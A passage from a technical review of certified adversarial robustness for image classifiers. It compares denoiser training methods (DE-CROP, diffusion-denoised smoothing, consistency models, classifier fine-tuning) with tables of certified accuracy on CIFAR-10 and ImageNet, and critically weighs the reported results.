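The stability loss applies to the original pictures and rewards only the correct top label. The cosine term uses the synthetic pictures. It compares the logits u of a noisy, denoised synthetic picture with the logits v of the clean original:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of logits point in the same direction, and training increases it because the full loss subtracts it. In the example above, the boundary sample's logits have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original's, and the interpolated sample's have 0.94. The denoiser therefore has to remove the Gaussian noise and undo the shift towards the wrong class. Unlike the stability loss, this term uses the scores of all the classes. It ignores the overall scale of the logits, so (8, 2, 0) matches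 (4, 1, 0) perfectly.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of pictures. It uses the classifier's features, the normalised activations just before the logits. Let a and a′ be features of two clean originals, b and b′ features of two denoised synthetic pictures, and k a function that is larger when two feature lists are more alike. In its usual squared form,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

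The three averages cancel if clean and denoised features have the same distribution. If the denoised features cluster elsewhere, pairs within each set are more alike than pairs across the sets, so the value is positive. The stability loss cannot detect this shift as long as the labels stay the same and the classifier remains confident.

The last term, L_disc, is the cross-entropy loss of a domain discriminator, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units that learns to distinguish the features of clean images from those of copies that were noised and then denoised. A gradient reversal layer between the classifier's features and the discriminator leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. The same training step therefore improves the discriminator and trains the denoiser to make the two sets of features harder to distinguish.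 The discriminator's gradients are unreliable early in training, so Nayak and colleagues gradually increase the weight given to those gradients.

Matching two sets does not ensure that each picture keeps its own class. A denoiser that turned cats into dogs and dogs into cats could leave the overall distribution unchanged. The stability and cosine terms prevent this because they compare each picture with its own original.

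### What each part added

Rows three to six each add one component to the row above. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability loss, 500 pictures | 20.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| With weight decay and light augmentation | 29.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
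| With boundary samples and cosine term | 31.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| With interpolated samples | 48.8 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| With discriminator | 54.0 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| With MMD (full DE-CROP) | 57.6 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Stability loss, 50,000 pictures | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |

The interpolated samples gave by far the largest gain, 17 points of standard accuracy. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of features. But these samples are also closer to the originals than the boundary samples are, so part of the gain could come from applying the cosine term to nearly clean images. Applying that term to the originals alone would test this, but the ablation doesn't include that run.

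Boundary samples matter less than the method's design suggests. Nayak and colleagues also tested a version that mixed the logits of random pairs from the same class instead, with no adversarial attack. Averaged over three runs, it reached 52.5% standard accuracy and 20.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.25. It kept about four fifths of DE-CROP's gain over the tuned baseline in standard accuracy and about three fifths in certified accuracy at that radius.

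How much the discriminator and MMD each contribute is less certain. Adding MMD raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 by 1.2 percentage points, or six images if the test set had 500. The discriminator's gain may come partly from longer training, because it is added only after the denoiser has been trained with the other losses.

DE-CROP restores accuracy better than robustness. Of the images classified correctly with DE-CROP, 47% had a certified radius of at least 0.25, compared with 72% when the denoiser was trained on all 50,000 images. At radius 0.5, DE-CROP certified 9.2% of all images tested, slightly less than the 10% achieved by giving every image the same label.

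Gaussian-noise training usually beats a denoiser, but it did much worse here. A classifier trained this way from scratch on the 500 pictures scored 10% at every radius. The constant score suggests that it gave every picture the same label. Nayak and colleagues describe it as predicting each class with equal probability, but such a classifier would split its votes and receive almost no certificates. The denoiser had the advantage of working with a classifier already trained on 50,000 pictures. Fine-tuning that classifier on the 500 noisy pictures would give a fairer comparison.

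DE-CROP also beat the stability loss with MemNet as the denoiser, at noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00, and with 10% of Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

### Do the extra terms help when data is plentiful?

Nayak and colleagues also trained the denoiser on 5%, 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50. They plot the results without listing the numbers. In the main paper they claim significant improvement at every training set size, including 100%, but in the supplement they call the benefit "limited" when there are many training images. DE-CROP's additions therefore seem to compensate mainly for missing data.

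By contrast, Verma and colleagues reported that two similar terms added 6.9 points at radius 0.5 with all of CIFAR-10. But several other numbers in their paper look unreliable, so it is unclear whether a defender with plenty of data should use these terms.

### Copying the target to get gradients

DE-CROP needs the classifier's gradients both to make its synthetic images and to train the denoiser. When the classifier can only be queried, Nayak and colleagues first train a surrogate to imitate its outputs. In their test, the classifier was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the surrogate was either a ResNet-18 or a half-size AlexNet. They report that certified accuracy was only marginally lower than with full access, and similar for both surrogates. They plot this comparison only at radii 0 and 0.25.

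The copying method comes from *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020). It needs the target's class probabilities and a set of other pictures, called proxy data, but no original training images. An image generator learns from the proxy data, and a search then looks for generated pictures that the target confidently assigns to a chosen class. The search scores 30 candidates, keeps the best ten, replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those ten, and repeats for up to ten rounds. The best picture and the target's probabilities for it become a training example for the copy.

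Bărbălău and colleagues trained a half-size AlexNet to copy one that had 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their proxy data came from CIFAR-100, a related set of small photographs, using only the 90 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10. The copy reached 79.0% accuracy with those 90 classes and 69.9% with only six proxy classes.

Neither paper reports the total number of queries, and Bărbălău and colleagues say they did not try to limit it. Their settings imply 30 to about 300 queries per generated picture. Making 50,000 pictures once would take 1.5 to 15 million queries, which would cost $1,500 to $15,000 at a tenth of a cent each. Making 50,000 new pictures in each of the 200 training epochs would take 300 million to 3 billion queries. Three billion is about half of what Zhang and colleagues' method needs to train one denoiser, and the defender can reuse a copy for every noise level.

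A customer with suitable proxy data could skip most of the search. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a copy trained on generated pictures reached 87.6% accuracy without the search and 90.0% with it. The search mattered more when the proxy data was very different. On photographs of monkeys, using a generator trained on human faces, it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 69.4%.

A provider may also mistake such queries for an attempt to steal its model. *Model-Guardian* (2025) describes a defence that detects synthetic queries and returns deceptive predictions. A well-meaning customer could then train a poor surrogate without knowing why. Asking the provider for permission first would avoid this.

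### Using images from elsewhere

A defender who has CIFAR-100 as proxy data could train the denoiser directly on its photographs, because the stability loss needs no true labels. This would be simpler than either copying or using DE-CROP's synthetic pictures. Liu and colleagues' denoisers improved accuracy on ImageNet classes missing from their training, which suggests that the pictures need not match the target's classes. Nayak and colleagues did not compare DE-CROP with a denoiser trained on outside pictures.

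Later defences use none of the original data. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Nayak, Rawal, Chakraborty and Inder Khatri, uses synthetic images instead. Its method removes fine detail that an attack may have corrupted, then uses a U-Net to restore what the classifier needs. The method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a strong set of attacks by 32 to 39 points, but it provides no certificate of robustness.

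In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Choi, Jeong and colleagues obtained certificates without any images from the task. Their denoiser is part of a public text-to-image model. With an unchanged ResNet-50, it certified 47.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49.2% for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At radius 1.0 the gap was wider, 27.4% to 33.2%. The text-to-image model had its own large training set, so this approach still depends on many images collected by others.

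The defender can also generate a few labelled pictures from the class names and fine-tune the denoiser on them through the frozen classifier. Choi and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text. At radius 0.5, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 29.6% to 31.8% on ImageNet and from 55.2% to 66.0% on STL-10.

Public models help least with specialised images, and defenders are also least likely to find substitute data for these. Even after Choi and colleagues fine-tuned both the denoiser and CLIP, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4.3% on diseased crops, 11.0% on satellite photographs and 5.8% on skin lesions. CLIP was part of the problem, since its ordinary accuracy on these sets was only 21% to 43%. For medical models that use text, *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, an alternative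 that adapts the text prompts so that the model stays accurate under Gaussian noise.

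## Does the training loss still matter when the denoiser is a large diffusion model?

Carlini and colleagues more than doubled the 2020 result on ImageNet with a diffusion model trained only to predict noise, without gradients from any classifier. The training loss therefore seems to matter less than it did for small denoisers. But it still matters, since later researchers gained a few points by fine-tuning the diffusion model for recognition. Others fine-tuned the classifier, sometimes for larger gains, but that gives up the original aim of leaving it unchanged.

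### One step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, each clean picture x gets a random timestep t and standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The factor α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so later timesteps contain more noise. The network takes x_t and t and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise ε. Training minimises ‖ε − ε̂‖².

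Randomized smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture, so the two formats have to be matched. Carlini and colleagues pick the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiply the noisy picture by √α_t. (The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so σ is twice as large on its scale.) They then run the network once and solve for the clean picture:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂)/√α_t.

Using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser takes no further training, and one model covers every noise level. It also removes the disadvantage of having only query access to the classifier, because the defender needs neither gradients nor a surrogate.

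Substituting the first formula into the second gives x̂ − x = σ(ε − ε̂), and therefore

‖ε − ε̂‖² = ‖x̂ − x‖²/σ².

The noise-prediction loss is the reconstruction loss divided by σ² and averaged over many noise levels. The same pixel error therefore counts 16 times as much at σ = 0.25 as at σ = 1.00. At any single noise level, the division doesn't change the best output, which is still the conditional mean of the clean picture. DnCNN, an earlier denoiser, also predicts the noise.

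The table gives certified accuracy in percent for frozen classifiers, with standard accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Radius | Salman and colleagues, full access | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 56 (72) | 76.7 (88.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 41 (62) | 63.0 (88.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 28 (62) | 45.3 (88.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 19 (44) | 32.1 (77.0) |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 33 (60) | 71.1 (82.8) |
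| ImageNet | 1.0 | 14 (38) | 54.3 (77.1) |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 6 (38) | 38.1 (77.1) |

The best earlier classifier trained for smoothing had reached 57.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues say their method is better up to radius 2.0, but in their table one specially trained system is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten points ahead at 3.0.

The CIFAR-10 figures may be somewhat high. Two later papers reran the method with the same type of classifier but 10,000 votes instead of 100,000, and reported certified accuracies of 55.6% and 57.0% at radius 0.5, compared with the original 63.0%. Judging by the slope of the published curve, using fewer votes explains only about one point of the difference. Gains from later methods are therefore best measured against the baseline in the same paper.

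### A better denoiser or a better classifier?

Carlini and colleagues changed the classifier as well as the denoiser. On CIFAR-10 they used a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. They also tested a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* adds a run with a ResNet-110, the architecture that Salman and colleagues had defended. All three classifiers were used with the same type of diffusion model, which had 50 million weights.

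| Denoiser | Frozen classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained through the classifier | ResNet-110 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion model | ViT | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 |

At radius 0.5, changing the denoiser added about 4 points, and changing the classifier added another 18. The rows come from separate papers that used different numbers of votes, but that can't explain such a large gap between the two effects.

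The diffusion model's 4-point gain is over a small denoiser trained through the classifier. Small denoisers trained only to restore pixels probably certified no more than 20% on this architecture, so among denoisers trained with a reconstruction loss, the diffusion model's gain was about 25 points. On CIFAR-10, then, switching from a small pixel denoiser to a much better one helped only slightly more than training the small one through the classifier.

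The denoiser mattered more on ImageNet. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, an unchanged ResNet-50 behind a diffusion model trained on ImageNet reached 49.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. That is 16 points above the 2020 result and level with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported for the same architecture trained on Gaussian noise. The remaining 22 points, up to 71.1%, came with BEiT, a large transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean pictures correctly. The larger gain from the denoiser fits the earlier suspicion that DnCNN's narrow field of view limited it on large pictures.

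Accuracy on clean pictures does not reliably predict how well a classifier works behind a denoiser. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) used the same ImageNet diffusion model with a smaller transformer whose clean accuracy was 85.2%, only 3.4 points below BEiT's. At σ = 1.00, the smaller transformer's smoothed standard accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 60.0% for BEiT. Carlini and colleagues similarly attribute the ViT's lead over the Wide-ResNet to the ViT's greater tolerance of the slightly unnatural pictures that a denoiser returns.

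The diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, so extra training data cannot explain the denoiser's share of the CIFAR-10 gain. But it trained on many noise levels, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training diffusion models on narrower ranges of noise and placing each before the same ViT. The table shows percentage accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images.

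| Noise levels in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| Every level from 0 to 1 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

Training on the full range of noise levels added 6 to 12 points over training at a single level, with the classifier and the type of loss unchanged. None of these papers varied the network's size alone, though the CIFAR-10 diffusion model has about 90 times as many weights as DnCNN. Testing a 2020 denoiser in front of the ViT would help show how much of the improvement came from the new denoiser.

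### The average is still blurry

A single denoising step returns an estimate of the conditional mean, which loses fine detail however large the network is. Running the whole generation process restores detail, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on the resulting images. Each standard sampling step adds fresh noise, and the model fills the gaps with plausible features that may belong to another class.

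A deterministic sampler follows a fixed path from the noisy picture to a realistic one, without adding fresh noise. At σ = 1.00 it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, and the ViT's from 50.8% to 54.0%. Blur evidently reduces accuracy far more for the weaker classifier, the Wide-ResNet. But the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for each vote, so a certificate from 10,000 votes would need more than 350,000 runs.

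Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, obtained a similar result in one step. They used a consistency model, a network trained to map any point on such a path directly to its end. In the earlier toy case, it would behave like sign(y), while a one-step diffusion model would behave like tanh(y). A realistic output can still show the wrong object, so they fine-tuned the model to keep its output close to the original image under LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images' features in a pretrained image network.

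The classifier, a ViT, stayed frozen throughout. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Denoiser | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion model used by Carlini and colleagues | 73.6 | 55.6 | 29.6 |
| One step of the newer model behind the consistency model | 76.2 | 58.8 | 32.4 |
| Consistency model | 77.2 | 59.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned on squared pixel error | 77.0 | 59.8 | 33.4 |
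| Consistency model, fine-tuned on LPIPS | 79.4 | 62.4 | 35.4 |

Fine-tuning with a pixel loss brought no improvement, while fine-tuning with LPIPS added about two points at each of these radii. The choice of loss therefore still mattered when the starting model was the same. Two points is only about ten images, but the gain appears at every radius above zero. LPIPS acts much like a surrogate classifier because it supplies gradients from a recognition network that the defender owns, so the method also suits a customer who can only query the classifier.

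### Sending the classifier's gradients into a diffusion model

Jeong and Shin used an approach closer to the 2020 method. They kept the classifier frozen and fine-tuned the diffusion model by backpropagating through the classifier, adding two terms to the usual denoising loss.

The first is the Brier loss, the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, and probability p for the true one, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 4p(1 − p)², compared with 1 − p for cross-entropy. Both are 0.5 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.98, cross-entropy gives 0.02 and the Brier loss 0.0016. At p = 0.02, cross-entropy gives 0.98 and the Brier loss 0.08. The Brier loss therefore concentrates training on pictures the classifier is undecided about, where a small improvement can change the votes. Jeong and Shin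 also leave out copies that the classifier gets confidently wrong.

The second term handles confident mistakes, such as when a diffusion model turns a noisy object into something else that often appears against the same background. When two noisy copies of a picture receive the same wrong label, this term pushes the classifier's probabilities for only one of them towards a uniform distribution. This turns a consistent mistake into a split vote, on which CERTIFY can abstain.

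On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the two terms together raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 59.8% to 61.9%. At σ = 1.00, they raised it from 32.5% to 36.7%, and standard accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6%. Guidance from the classifier plausibly helps more at higher noise because the denoiser has more to reconstruct.

Jeong and Shin also tried cross-entropy with true labels, which is essentially the 2020 classification loss. In a system that combined three noise levels, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 37.4% to 39.6%, while the Brier loss alone reached 41.7%. Both losses lowered standard accuracy by almost three points. The classification loss therefore still helped, but much less than it had helped Salman and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 denoisers, which gained at least 21 points at that radius from training through the classifier.

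Tuning a denoiser through one classifier may tie it to that classifier. Li and colleagues compared a diffusion model, tuned through a Wide-ResNet with Jeong and Shin's method, with their own LPIPS-tuned consistency model. At radius 0.5, the two had almost the same certified accuracy on the Wide-ResNet (59.2% and 59.8%), but the LPIPS model led by about five points on both a ViT and a ResNet-56. Part of that lead probably comes from the consistency model, which was ahead before any fine-tuning.

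### Fine-tuning the classifier instead

A provider willing to change the classifier can train it on denoised images. Carlini and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% with the Wide-ResNet and from 63.0% to 65.5% with the ViT, so the weaker classifier again gained more.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (September 2025) develops this approach. Covariate shift means that a model receives inputs distributed differently from its training data. Here the leftover error σ(ε − ε̂) causes the shift by moving each denoised image away from the clean one. The paper attributes the shift to misestimated noise, but a better estimate could only reduce it, not eliminate it. Even a perfect conditional mean differs from the original image because the noise has destroyed some of the information.

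The proposed objective trains the classifier's weights φ on the worst noise that the defender can find:

min over φ of E[max over ε of −log F_y(x̂(ε))].

Finding the true maximum is impractical, so the method draws random noise, takes a gradient step that increases the classifier's loss, denoises the result, and trains the classifier on it with the true label. The gradient passes through the denoiser, whose weights stay fixed. The 2020 method instead trained the denoiser and kept the classifier fixed.

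| Classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 |

Ordinary fine-tuning provides most of the CIFAR-10 gain and about half of the ImageNet gain. The adversarial step's lead on ImageNet is five or six images out of only 100 tested. The paper also claims records for average certified radius, but those averages appear to include only correctly classified images. Other papers count misclassified images as having zero radius, which lowers the average.

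The paper trains the classifier because retraining a diffusion model with a stability-type loss would take too much compute. But Jeong and Shin had already shown that fine-tuning one is feasible, and the paper's tables do not include their method. In Jeong and Shin's comparison at σ = 0.50, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.6% with no fine-tuning, 53.3% with a tuned denoiser, 52.7% with a tuned classifier and 53.5% with both. Li and colleagues found 59.8% with no fine-tuning, 62.4% with a tuned denoiser, 63.4% with a tuned classifier and 64.8% with both. So a defender who must leave a strong classifier frozen loses little certified accuracy. Nobody has made this comparison with a ResNet-110, which gained far more from its own fine-tuning.

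Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, also changed the classifier, though on ImageNet they trained only 0.9 million added weights, about 1% of the classifier's size. They argue that some denoised pictures no longer show the original object, and that training the classifier to give these the original label is harmful. Their loss therefore uses only the denoised copies that the classifier still labels correctly. If it labels every copy of a picture correctly, the method also trains on adversarial versions of those copies. Removing this condition for adversarial training reduced standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00 from 48.1% to 11.2%.

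On ImageNet, the method reached 71.9% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0. Carlini and colleagues had reached 71.1% and 29.5% with a frozen classifier more than three times as large. The gain again came mainly at large radii.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the separate denoiser and classifier with one network. They trained it to represent a picture similarly at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to classify noisy pictures directly. Its accuracy on ImageNet was higher than that of diffusion-based methods by 5.3 points on average and by up to 11.6 at larger radii, and it needed about 85 times less computation at inference. That saving may matter more than the accuracy to a provider free to train a new model, but the method doesn't help someone who has to keep an existing classifier.

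### The highest certified accuracies

The table gives the highest percentages in these papers for systems that pair a diffusion-based denoiser with a classifier.

| Dataset | Radius | Frozen classifier | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 79.4 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 45.3 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1 | 74 |
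| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3 | 64 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 40 | 56 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 30 | 40 |

On CIFAR-10, the frozen results at radii 0.25 and 1.0 come from Li and colleagues (2024). On ImageNet, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) supplies the last two frozen results, which it obtained by rerunning Carlini and colleagues' 2022 method. The other frozen results are Carlini and colleagues' own. The first two fine-tuned results come from Jang and colleagues, and the rest come from the 2025 adversarial method. The 2025 paper's ImageNet figures, both frozen and fine-tuned, have margins of error of about ±10 points because the test was small. In tests on 1,000 images, which give more reliable estimates, Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1% at radius 1.5 and 29.5% at radius 2.0 with a frozen classifier, while Jang and colleagues certified 60.1% at radius 1.0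 and 45.8% at radius 1.5 with a fine-tuned one.

As in the 2020 tables, each cell uses the noise level that works best for its radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) instead covers all the radii with one system by choosing a noise level for each picture. A second smoothed network picks the level, and the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which that choice provably stays the same and the radius within which the label does. Each of these two certificates may fail with probability α/2, so the total stays at α. On CIFAR-10, the extra network raised the time per certificate from 14 to 23 seconds.

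The method does not raise the figures in the table. With a frozen BEiT on ImageNet, it certified 54.6% at radius 0.5, 40.4% at 1.0 and 15.6% at 2.0. Fine-tuning the classifier raised these to 60.6%, 48.0% and 17.0%. In the same experiments, the frozen BEiT with a fixed noise level of σ = 0.50 certified more than either version at the two smaller radii (64.4% at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0), but could certify nothing at 2.0.
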